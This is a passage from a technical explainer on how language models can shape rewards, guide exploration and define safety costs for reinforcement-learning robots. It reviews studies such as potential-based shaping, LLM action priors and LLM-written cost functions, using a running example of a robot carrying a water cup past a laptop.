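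The margin is narrow, and the method does not guarantee it. If the step penalty had been 0.1, each step far from water would have earned 0.85. Wandering for a full episode of 100 steps would have earned 85 points, compared with little more than 50 for going straight to the goal. This risk arose because GPT-3 judged dry squares "good", although a blank square was neutral in the prompt's example.

The rewards also give a robot that has not yet found the goal an incentive to drown. Without the bonuses, a robot that wanders until time runs out loses 100 points, but one that walks straight into the water loses only 3, because drowning ends the episode. With the bonuses, a robot loses 5 points by wandering far from water and 3.7 by drowning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the smaller penalty for long walks, which a constant bonus with no information about water would also provide.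 Choi and colleagues compared only training with GPT-3's bonuses and training without any, so their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the information about water.

### Reward that cancels out

Researchers knew long before language models that rewarding an agent for intermediate steps could be dangerous. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts how an agent built by Randløv and Alstrøm learned to drive in circles because doing so kept earning it the extra reward. In a boat-race gridworld by Leike and colleagues, the agent receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, so it can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by completing laps.

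Both agents profit from a loop that returns them to where they started. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward shaping that rules this out. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

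$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see what this does to a whole episode of $T$ steps, add up the discounted extra rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)\right]$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens to every state between the first and the last, and the sum reduces to

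$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot affect this amount, because it depends only on the starting state. The argument works from any state, so the value of every action changes as follows:

$$\tilde Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so the best action stays the best.

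### The guarantee applies to good advice too

Suppose a language model correctly judges that a cup of water should not be above a laptop. The designer sets $\Phi = -1$ when the cup is above the laptop and $\Phi = 0$ otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Moving the cup over the laptop brings an extra reward of $0.9 \times (-1) - 0 = -0.9$. Moving it away at the next step brings $0 - (-1) = 1$, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the penalty is fully cancelled.

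If the task reward does not penalise wetting the laptop, the keyboard route is still optimal. Its return is 0.95, as in the first section, and the detour's is 0.90, with or without the potential. A robot that trains for long enough will therefore carry the cup over the laptop, even though the language model's judgement was correct.

If GPT-3's judgements of the island were used as potentials, the robot would gain reward by stepping into the water. Choi and colleagues added their bonuses directly and only mention the potential-based form as an option. In that form, the water would need a potential of zero, because entering it ends the episode. The robot would lose reward as it approached the water, but the last step into it would bring $0 - (-0.3) = +0.3$, which would give back what it had lost. An optimal robot would still avoid the water, but only because drowning would keep it from earning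 the 50 points at the goal.

The same cancellation protects the robot from the model's mistakes. If the model also flags water above a baking tray as a hazard, the robot may avoid the tray at first, but with enough experience it will learn that the shorter route is better. A plain penalty of 0.1 for crossing would instead change which route is optimal. It would lower the return of the direct route over the laptop to 0.85, correctly making the detour optimal, but it would also make the robot permanently take a needless detour around the tray. A designer who used plain penalties with a model as prone to false alarms as Gemini-3-pro could expect many such needless detours.

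Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only a potential-based extra reward is certain to preserve the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to all changes to a reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged. An extra reward that can account for a hazard missing from the original reward can therefore also distort the task, so a designer has to decide whether missing the hazard or distorting the task would be worse.

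A potential can still prevent accidents during training, provided that the task reward already penalises them. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials as its initial estimates of value. For a broad class of policies, the two agents also behave identically. A language model's judgements, used as potentials, are therefore a prior that experience gradually overwrites. An agent that starts with a low estimate for the space above the laptop will tend to try other routes first. It may need few spills to confirm that estimate if spills lower its reward, but if they don't, every safe crossing will teach it that the model was too cautious.

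### When the model's answers are unreliable

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used differences in score to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states from the environment.
2. Describe each pair to a language model and ask which state is closer to completing the task.
3. Train a small neural network to give each state a score $\sigma(s)$ that fits these answers.
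4. Train the agent with the change in score as its reward, $r(s_t) = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$.

The network treats the difference between two scores as a measure of how likely the model is to prefer one state to the other:

$$P(s_b \succ s_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma(s_b) - \sigma(s_a))}}$$

If the model prefers $s_b$ in a share $p$ of its answers, the best fit to that pair alone is a difference of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.2 when nine answers in ten favour $s_b$ and 0.4 when six in ten do. When the answers split evenly, the difference is zero, and moving between the two states brings no reward. The agent therefore gets weak guidance where the model is inconsistent, instead of strong guidance that may be wrong.

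Lin and colleagues first measured how often four models correctly ranked 1,000 pairs of states in gridworlds where the agent must reach a target, sometimes by finding keys and unlocking doors.

| Model | No locked door (%) | One locked door (%) | Two locked doors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama-3 70B | 93 | 89 | 90 |
| Mixtral | 76 | 65 | 60 |
| Llama-3 8B | 69 | 54 | 58 |

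With one answer per pair from GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B, agents learned fastest and reached the highest final reward when the reward was the difference in score. They did worse with the usual practice of using the score itself as the reward. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, every method failed once there was a locked door.

The researchers then simulated asking each question up to 10 times by adding random errors to correct rankings, so that between 60% and 90% were right. In the gridworld with two locked doors, the agent learned nothing from a single set of rankings with 60% accuracy, but with ten such sets its return was almost optimal. Asking Mixtral itself five times also improved training in all four environments where they tried it.

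The simulated result depends on errors being independent. If each of ten answers is right 60% of the time, most answers are right for 63% of pairs and wrong for 17%, and the rest are ties. The network can improve on this by learning from similar states. But a model that misjudges a situation will probably misjudge it each time. If nine of its ten answers wrongly rate something as safe, repetition produces a confident score in the wrong direction. Errors about hazards may often be repeated in this way. For example, Qwen3-32B's unusually high miss rate for hazards that could injure someone suggests a gap in its knowledge more than random slips.

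The guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to this method either, because it covers rewards that are added to a task reward. Lin and colleagues replaced the task reward with the differences in score, plus a penalty for each step or for joint effort. Without discounting, the differences add up to the score of the last state minus that of the first. If the model gave the wrong final state the highest score, the robot would learn to go there. Any drop in score for a danger on the way would cancel out, as with the cup.

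In these tests, the model had to recognise progress in gridworlds and three standard simulated control tasks, none of which involved hazards. The closest thing to a safety problem was a simulated hopping robot that should move forward without falling. Weaker models favoured going faster over simply moving forward, and with those models, agents trained on differences in score did worse than agents trained on the score itself. The method also needs states sampled at random from the environment. The researchers acknowledge that this is easy in most simulators but may be impossible in the real world. A designer would also not want to sample a cup tipping over a laptop on a real desk.

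### Letting the model write the reward function

A language model can also write the reward function as a computer program. The model does its work before training, so the robot doesn't have to wait for an answer at every step, and people can read the program before they use it. For the cup, a model might write something like this:

```python
def reward(s):
    progress = s.previous_distance - s.distance   # towards the far side
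    effort = -0.001 * sum(t**2 for t in s.joint_torques)
    hazard = -0.02 if s.cup_over_laptop and s.cup_has_water else 0
    return progress + effort + hazard
```

The first term is a difference in potential, apart from the discount, so the robot gains nothing by moving the cup back and forth. The second discourages movements that strain the motors. The third contains the knowledge about water and laptops. It is a plain penalty, so it can change the optimal policy. This penalty works only if the simulator has variables for whether the cup holds water and whether it is above the laptop. If the simulator treats the laptop as an unnamed box, the model has nothing to refer to.

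The best-known early example is Eureka, which researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023. They gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, and it wrote several candidate reward functions. The researchers used each candidate to train a separate policy in simulation. GPT-4 then received the results, including how the value of each reward term had changed during training, and wrote improved versions. On most of the 29 tasks in the study, the final reward functions worked better than ones written by experts.

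In 2024, DrEureka applied the method to real robots. The researchers added safety instructions to the prompt, such as keeping the robot's body stable and its movements smooth, and GPT-4 turned them into reward terms. GPT-4 also chose how much to vary physical properties such as friction during training, so that the policy would cope with the differences between simulation and reality. A real four-legged robot trained this way could walk on a yoga ball. Safety here meant protecting the robot from falls and strain, and the researchers chose the safety instructions. The experiments did not test whether GPT-4 would have thought of a hazard like the laptop unprompted.

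A robot can exploit a written penalty as it can any other reward. In the program above, the hazard term subtracts 0.02 from the reward for every step that the cup spends above the laptop. Suppose the direct route takes ten such steps, for a total penalty of 0.2, and the extra effort of the detour incurs a penalty of 0.15. The detour then gives the robot a higher reward, as the designer intended. But if the robot can cross at twice the speed with little extra effort, it spends only five steps above the laptop and loses 0.1. It will then rush the cup over the keyboard, which makes a spill more likely. It could also pour the water out before it crosses, since the program checks whether the cup has water but does not reward the robot for delivering any.

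Choosing among candidate reward functions can make this worse. A strong hazard penalty often produces a slower policy, so a designer who picks the candidate whose policy completes the task fastest will tend to pick one with a weak penalty or none. The selection measure therefore has to count accidents as well, and someone has to specify which accidents, which is the problem the language model was supposed to solve.

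Rewards derived from language models remain difficult to check. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) lists open problems with them, including hidden biases, poor matches between text and what the robot observes, and the need for verification against reward hacking. The paper's own method, tested in simulation, scores progress by comparing camera images with a description of the goal, and adds a bonus near completion that is not potential-based. A robot might therefore collect more reward by staying just short of the goal than by finishing, unless the designer ends the episode or adds a large enough reward for success.

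## How can a language model guide which actions the robot tries?

A language model can help before the first spill if its judgements affect the robot's choice of action and not only its reward. This is usually done with an action prior, a probability distribution over actions that the designer supplies in advance. Learning then pulls the policy towards this prior. If the prior gives a low probability to carrying the cup over the laptop, the robot will seldom try that route, even on its first day.

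### Combining the model's suggestions with experience

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used a frozen language model, one that receives no further training, as the prior. The model reads a description of the state $s$ and suggests an action. Its answer varies from one request to the next, and the frequency of each action $a$ among its answers is the prior $p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)$. The agent then maximises its reward minus a penalty for departing from the prior:

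$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \Bigl(\gamma^t r_t - \alpha\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and large when the policy often takes actions that the prior considers unlikely. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the agent knows the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, the best trade-off in state $s$ is

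$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\alpha\bigr)$$

Yan and colleagues derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. The language model estimates how plausible each action is before any experience, the exponential represents how well the action is likely to turn out, and their product is the posterior.

Computing the whole distribution would take many requests to the model, so the practical version uses a sample:

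1. Ask the language model for an action $k$ times, and convert each answer into something the agent can do.
2. Estimate $Q$ for each of the $k$ proposals.
3. Pick one proposal at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$.

As $k$ grows, this procedure approaches the exact posterior. Yan and colleagues trained with $k = 5$. The conversion in step 1 is necessary because models do not always choose permitted actions. In one example, the model had to choose from a list of ten actions to get a phone onto an armchair, and three of its five answers were not on the list.

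### Results in text worlds and a gridworld

None of the tests involved a robot. ALFWorld describes household tasks in text and offers up to 50 actions at a time. Overcooked is a cooking game, also in text form, that offers up to eight actions. In Frozen Lake, the agent moves in four directions on a grid and has to reach a goal without falling into a hole.

In ALFWorld tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, the language model Qwen-1.5 7B alone succeeded 19% of the time. Using learned values to choose among five of its proposals raised this to 62%, and ten proposals gave 77%, but fifteen gave only 65%. A longer list is more likely to include the right action, but it also includes more actions whose values the agent never learned. On tasks the agent had not trained on, success rose from 4% with one proposal to 38% with five. Ordinary DQN, which had to explore all the actions, had trouble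 starting to learn. The language model alone could not solve Frozen Lake or the harder of two Overcooked tasks, but an agent that learned from its proposals solved both with less experience than DQN needed.

The paper's claimed saving of over 90% in samples comes from a single task, making a salad in Overcooked, which the agents learned from recordings of earlier play. An agent earns a reward of about 0.4 for chopping the ingredients and a further 1 for delivering the dish. With about 1,200 recorded steps, a standard offline algorithm called CQL earned 1.01 with the model's proposals and 0.32 without them. Without the proposals, CQL still earned 0.32 with about 12,000 steps and succeeded only with about 24,000. The exact saving is uncertain because the share of bad examples rises from about half in the smallest recording to 70% in the largest. That rise can't explain the large difference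 at 1,200 steps, where both agents learned from the same recording.

### How a prior can hide the safe route

Suppose the cup-carrying robot can go over the keyboard, over a corner of the laptop, or around the laptop. The designer asks a language model for the next step towards the far side without mentioning safety, so the model mostly suggests the direct route. The reward, however, penalises spills, and the robot has already learned accurate values.

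| Route | Prior | $Q/\alpha$ | Prior × $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the keyboard | 0.70 | 1 | 1.90 | 0.40 |
| Over the corner | 0.25 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| Around the laptop | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

With equal priors, the robot would go around the laptop 67% of the time. With this prior it does so only 21% of the time, even though the detour has the highest $Q$-value. The detour leads the keyboard route by 2 in $Q/\alpha$, but it would need a lead of more than $\ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.6$ to become the more likely of the two. Halving $\alpha$ doubles the lead and raises the detour's share to 52%.

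Sampling makes things worse because, with $k = 5$, the detour is missing from the proposals on $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of visits, and the robot then cannot choose it, whatever its value. Overall, the robot goes around the laptop on about 13% of visits. Yan and colleagues' DQN variant also uses only the proposed actions to estimate a state's value, so it underestimates a state whose one good action is missing.

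The danger is greatest before the robot has learned anything. If all the values start out equal, the posterior equals the prior, and the robot carries the cup over the keyboard on 70% of its first trips. A robot that picked routes at random would take that route on 33%. A prior that gave the keyboard route a probability of 0.05 would lower the initial rate to 5% without the robot having to tip a cup first. That is still about five crossings in the first hundred trips, so a robot that must never cross the keyboard also needs a mechanism that blocks the action.

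A prior can also keep influencing the trained robot's behavior where potential-based shaping cancels out. Suppose the robot whose reward ignores spills has only two routes, the keyboard route, which returns 0.95, and the detour, which returns 0.90. The language model correctly disfavors the keyboard route, giving it a probability of 0.05. The fully trained robot then crosses the keyboard on 8% of trips at $\alpha = 0.1$ and on 89% at $\alpha = 0.01$. Yan and colleagues used both settings, for different tasks. A designer who tunes $\alpha$ for fast learning therefore also changes how often the robot carries water over the laptop, perhaps without noticing. The prior's lasting influence also preserves the language model's mistakes, unless the designer has some way to correct an overconfident prior.

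### SayCan, an early version on a real robot

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, had already multiplied a language model's preference by a learned value in a real kitchen. Their system, SayCan, chooses among short skills such as "pick up the sponge". The language model gives the probability that a skill's description is a sensible next step for the user's instruction. A value function, trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimates the probability that the robot can complete the skill from where it is. The robot performs the skill with the highest product:

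$$\text{skill} = \arg\max_{i}\ p_{\text{LLM}}(i \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{success} \mid s, i)$$

SayCan used its value function to keep the language model's suggestions practical. When asked to help with a spilled drink, for example, a language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one. On 101 kitchen tasks, SayCan performed nearly twice as well as versions without the value function.

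Neither factor in SayCan's score measures danger. A robot that had often practiced carrying cups would have a high estimated chance of success at carrying one over a laptop, because success means only that the cup arrives. The language model also didn't guide exploration, because the robot had learned its skills beforehand.

### From menus of actions to motor commands

A language model can choose from a list of skills, but it cannot easily give a probability for every possible combination of motor commands. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* by having language models write a controller. Their method, GuidedSAC, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous movement that can learn from actions its own policy did not choose. One model, the advisor, reviews the robot's latest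 attempt and decides whether to intervene. If it does, another model writes a short program that computes a correction $\Delta a$. The robot executes $a + \Delta a$ instead of its own action $a$, and SAC learns from the result.

In MountainCar, a simulated car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Plain SAC learned to stay still, which saves effort. SAC with a bonus for visiting new states found the way up after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC earned high rewards as soon as the guidance began, at step 50,000. On a simulated 17-joint humanoid, GuidedSAC at first learned more slowly than plain SAC. Its reward rose sharply after 700,000 steps, when the guidance began, and ended higher than that of the other methods.

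Ma and colleagues also prove that the policy converges to the optimal one, on a condition. If $\pi$ is the robot's own policy and $\tilde\pi$ is its behaviour with the interventions, then

$$V^{\tilde\pi}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

where $V$ is the expected return from a state. They call this reasonable because the advisor can always decline to intervene. But the advisor would have to recognise every state in which its advice is worse than the robot's own choice, and language models are not that reliable. The condition also concerns reward alone. If the reward ignores spills, advice to take the cup straight over the keyboard satisfies it.

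*LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) trains a prior for motor commands. It connects the language model Llama 2 7B to new layers that convert the robot's states and actions into the model's internal representation, and trains these layers to predict an expert's next action. It then freezes the combined model and uses it as the prior while a much smaller policy learns by trial and error.

In CLEVR-Robot, a simulated task of arranging five balls with 40 possible moves, the prior raised average success from 15.1% to 27.2%. In Meta-World, where a simulated arm moves continuously, it raised average success from 2.7% to 15.2%. It is unclear how much of these gains came from text, because the prior had also learned from expert demonstrations and the comparison policy had not. Knowledge from text would matter most on tasks that the demonstrations did not cover. On the harder of these, success rose from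 0.7% to 14.0% in CLEVR-Robot and from 0.5% to 5.8% in Meta-World, which suggests that the prior generalises somewhat. When Liu and colleagues ran the prior directly in Meta-World, it beat both the policy it had guided and the one that learned alone, though it is far larger than either. A prior built on the smaller TinyLlama sometimes made the policy perform worse than it did with no prior.

LaGO also measures the distance between policy and prior in the opposite direction from Yan and colleagues, so it penalises the policy mainly for neglecting actions the prior favours, and only weakly for taking actions to which the prior gives low probability. Suppose a policy takes a dangerous action half the time and a safe one the other half. As the prior probability of the dangerous action approaches zero, Yan and colleagues' KL penalty grows without limit, while LaGO's penalty, before weighting,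 never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69). Where the moves are discrete, LaGO uses only the prior's single preferred move, so it treats a dangerous alternative the same as a merely pointless one.

### Asking the model less often

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores a language model's advice in a memory and reuses it, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the model before every movement. Before training, the model supplies subgoals and example routes. The agent adds its own successful routes as it learns and consults the model again only when nothing in the memory has been useful for several episodes. A check discards new suggestions if the model's confidence in them is low.

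The memory affects learning through the advantage $A_t$, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. MIRA adds a utility $U_t$, which is higher the more closely a step matches a promising stored route:

$$\tilde A_t = \eta_t A_t + \xi_t U_t$$

During training, $\eta_t$ rises to 1 and $\xi_t$ falls to 0, so the robot gradually stops using the advice and follows only the reward. In a gridworld where the agent needs a key to open a door, MIRA used about 30 calls to the language model per run. An earlier method, LLM4Teach, needed more than 500 to reach a similar final return.

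Nourzad and Joe-Wong tested MIRA only in gridworlds. In one of these, LavaCrossing, the agent cannot leave the lava once it enters, and MIRA learned to cross faster than the methods they compared it with. But $U_t$ is never negative. A step into lava gets zero, the same as a harmless step that matches no stored route, so the memory doesn't record what to avoid. The model can separately make the policy slightly less likely to choose an action. In Frozen Lake, the prompt gave the model a map with the holes marked and asked for a route around them, so the test doesn't show whether the model could spot a hazard itself, only that it could plan a route.

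### Is faster learning safer learning?

A robot that needs fewer trials should have fewer accidents if each trial is equally risky, but a prior can change the risk per trial. Suppose that 1% of keyboard crossings end in a spill and that the robot chooses its routes in the same proportions throughout training. A robot that explores at random for 10,000 trips crosses the keyboard on a third of them and spills about 33 cups. With the prior from the table above, the robot crosses the keyboard on 70% of its trips. It spills about 7 cups if the prior cuts training to 1,000 trips, but about 35 if the prior only halves the number of trips, which is slightly more than with no prior. The saving in Overcooked doesn't make exploration safer, because those agents learned only from recordings.

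Return is a poor measure of how often an agent has accidents. In the Frozen Lake experiment by Yan and colleagues, the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. An average of 0.5 could mean that it reaches the goal in half of the episodes and never falls, or that it reaches the goal in three-quarters of them and falls in the rest. Ma and colleagues argue that agents that seek novelty may discover new ways to fall into holes, while their own agent heads for the goal, but they did not count the falls. Gao and colleagues note that agents trained without constraints in Safety Gym earned high returns while violating the safety limits.

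| Study | Where tested | Hazards in the tests | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Text worlds, one gridworld | Holes | Reward |
| Ma and colleagues | Toy games, simulated control | Holes, a cliff, falling over | Reward |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated manipulation | No separate hazard | Reward, success |
| Nourzad and Joe-Wong | Gridworlds | Holes, lava | Return, success |

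Choi and colleagues counted accidents on their island and also checked what the agents learned. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) measure both return and cost throughout learning, in simulation and on real hardware. Their prior is a cautious policy that they train on earlier data or in a simulator, and it contains no language model. Before each action, their method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

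Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe from the start. A language model that suggests the keyboard route 70% of the time would not meet this assumption.

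## How can a language model define what counts as unsafe?

SOOPER's proof limits only the harm that the cost function records, so it would not cover spills if the designer of the cup-carrying robot had penalised only collisions. Researchers have tried to derive the missing cost from a sentence such as "keep water away from the laptop". Their methods have steadily reduced the programming this takes, but most still require a person to think of the sentence.

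### A network that learns to read rules

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced HazardWorld, a set of tasks in which every episode comes with a written rule. In the gridworld version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a map with lava, water and grass. In the other version, a simulated robot drives to a goal among obstacles, some of which move. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. Some rules limit how often something happens, such as crossing lava no more than five times. Others set a minimum distance, such as staying more than two steps from water, or forbid a sequence, such as walking on water after walking on grass.

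The agent has two parts, an interpreter and a policy. The interpreter takes in the rule and the squares around the agent, and marks each square as forbidden or allowed. It also predicts how many violations the rule permits, and for rules about order it keeps track of where the agent has been. The policy receives the marks along with its ordinary observations, and the learning algorithm uses the marks as the cost.

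The interpreter has to learn what words like "lava" mean. Yang and colleagues trained it by letting an agent wander at random and using the true cost function to work out which squares the interpreter should have marked. They then trained the policy from the interpreter's predictions alone. A programmer therefore still has to write a true cost for every kind of rule, and an agent has to break the rules before the interpreter can learn them.

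This method lets the agent reuse what it has learned. The researchers changed the rewards, supplied rules in wordings the agent had not seen, and gave it no further signals from the true cost. The agent earned up to 11 times the reward of the comparison methods, and its violations were lower by a factor of up to 1.8. But the underlying constraints were the same as in training, so an interpreter that had learned about lava, water and grass would provide no guidance about a laptop.

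### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

A pretrained language model already has some idea of what lava is. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used two such models to do without the true cost during training:

1. GPT-3.5 condenses the user's rule, which may be long or vague, into a short statement of what to avoid.
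2. A small pretrained encoder turns this statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, $h_c$. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
3. A program describes the agent's observation and action in words, using fixed templates, and the same encoder turns the description into a second embedding, $h_o$.
4. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the predicted cost is 1:

$$\hat c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|} > T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

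The fraction is the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold $T$ was 0.4 in the gridworld and 0.55 in the robot tasks. The predicted costs are then used to update a Lagrange multiplier in the usual way.

Lou and colleagues first fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of rules, so that two rules against the same thing would have similar embeddings and other pairs would not. In the gridworld, this cut the share of violations the predictor missed from 13.4% to 2.0%. About one in ten of the steps the predictor flagged was harmless, with or without the fine-tuning.

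Lou and colleagues tested the method on two layouts from HazardWorld's grid and on three robot navigation tasks with 8, 16 and 24 hazards. One comparison agent learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, and ignored the rules. The others received the true cost and used either PPO with a Lagrange multiplier or, in the robot tasks, the constrained updates of Achiam and colleagues. In the published charts, the agent with predicted costs broke the rules less often than plain PPO and about as often as the agents with true costs, or less often in some tasks. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms explain the lower rates in those tasks, because a predictor that flags risky but permitted moves makes the policy more cautious.

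Obeying the rule did not always reduce reward. On a grid with randomly scattered hazards, the agents with predicted costs and with a Lagrange multiplier both earned more than plain PPO. The researchers' explanation is that finishing quickly leaves less time for violations, and the rewards in this game shrink with time.

In the other layout, lava fills the grid except for one winding path. There the agent broke the rules 3.2 times per episode on average, and 6.8 times when GPT-3.5 did not condense the rules first. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether a step broke the rule gave the lowest reward and the most violations. GPT-4 did better, but still worse than comparing embeddings. Both models are several generations old, so the ranking might be different today.

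The method shifts some of the programmer's work to writing templates and, like the bonuses of Choi and colleagues, still needs another component to detect that the cup is above the laptop. Similarity of meaning is also a crude test of whether a rule has been broken. "The cup is above the laptop" and "the cup is not above the laptop" share almost all their words, so an encoder may place both close to the rule. A description of a single step also won't include the fact that the agent walked on grass a minute ago, unless the template mentions it.

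### Safe for now, but doomed

A cost that marks only the moment of harm has another weakness. Suppose a robot is driving straight at a hazard at $v = 1$ m/s, cannot steer, and can brake at $a = 2$ m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{1^2}{2 \times 2} = 0.25 \text{ m}$$

When the robot is 0.20 m from the hazard, its cost is zero because it has touched nothing. But even if it brakes as hard as it can, it will hit the hazard at about 0.45 m/s. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls such states safe yet infeasible.

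These states are especially misleading for a robot that learns from recordings. People who collect data on a real robot usually stop it just before it crashes, so the recording ends in a doomed state but contains no crash. A learner that treats every recorded state as safe may copy the approach and crash when nobody is there to stop it.

The remedy is to learn a second kind of value, which measures whether harm can still be avoided. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ is unsafe, and zero or negative if it is safe. The feasible value function is

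$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The maximum gives the worst moment of a trajectory that starts in $s$, and the minimum gives the policy whose worst moment is least bad. Some policy can avoid harm altogether if and only if the result is zero or less. Unlike the average cost in a CMDP, this value depends only on the worst moment.

An agent can learn these values from single steps. Where action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

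$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Bigl\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\Bigr\}$$

Each update passes danger back one step and weakens it slightly. If safe states have $h = -1$ and unsafe ones have $h = +1$, a state where even the best action leads to harm after $k$ steps has the value $-1 + 2\gamma^k$.

In $t$ seconds of hard braking, the robot covers $t - t^2$ metres. With steps of 0.05 s, it has covered 0.1875 m after five steps and would have covered 0.21 m after six, so it reaches the hazard during the sixth step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the doomed state then has a value of 0.06, and a small error would make it look safe. If the cost function also labels everything within 0.10 m of the hazard as unsafe, the value rises to 0.46, because the robot enters this zone during the third step. It has covered 0.1275 m by the end of that step.

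| Steps | Distance from the hazard (m) | Label without a margin | Label with a 0.10 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | 0.153 | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | 0.110 | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | 0.073 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 4 | 0.040 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 5 | 0.013 | Safe | Unsafe |
| 6 | Hazard reached | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A discount factor closer to 1 would also raise the value. However, when a learned model predicts the robot's motion, its errors build up with every step, and a margin reduces the number of steps the model has to predict. But the margin also causes false alarms. A robot moving at 0.1 m/s could stop within 3 mm, but it would still count as unsafe at 0.08 m from the hazard.

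### A language model writes a cautious cost function

Xue and colleagues built their method, PROCO, around such a margin. It learns a policy entirely from recordings that contain few violations or none. A language model writes the cost function, and a learned model of the robot's motion then imagines the accidents that the recordings lack:

1. People describe what each number in the robot's observation means and state the safety rule, including any limits. The language model writes a short Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one. The prompt asks it to be "a little more conservative" than the rule.
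2. A program runs the function on a set of at most 100 recorded unsafe transitions. It has to flag every one.
3. The program then runs the function on the safe recordings. It has to flag between 10% and 30% of them.
4. If the function fails either test, the language model receives the result and writes a new version. It gets at most ten attempts, after which the program keeps the version that came closest.
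5. Seven neural networks learn from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The five most accurate become the dynamics model.
6. Starting from recorded states, the dynamics model predicts what would happen if the robot followed its current policy with some random noise. A predicted step counts as unsafe if any of the five networks leads to a state that the cost function flags. PROCO keeps the unsafe steps and discards the rest.
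7. The feasible value function learns from these imagined accidents and from the recordings, which the new cost function has relabelled. An existing algorithm then uses it to train the policy.

In one task, a simulated robot has to push a box without coming within 0.3 m of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, first wrote a function with a hazard distance of 0.30 m, which flagged only 2% of the safe data. The second version used 0.60 m and flagged 40%. The third and final version used 0.45 m.

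In another task, a two-legged robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. A margin of 5% below this limit caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, and a margin of 10% caught 99, so the language model raised the margin to 15%. The robot's observation contains only its speed at the end of each step, but it may have moved faster during the step. The recorded violations revealed this problem, which o4-mini had not accounted for.

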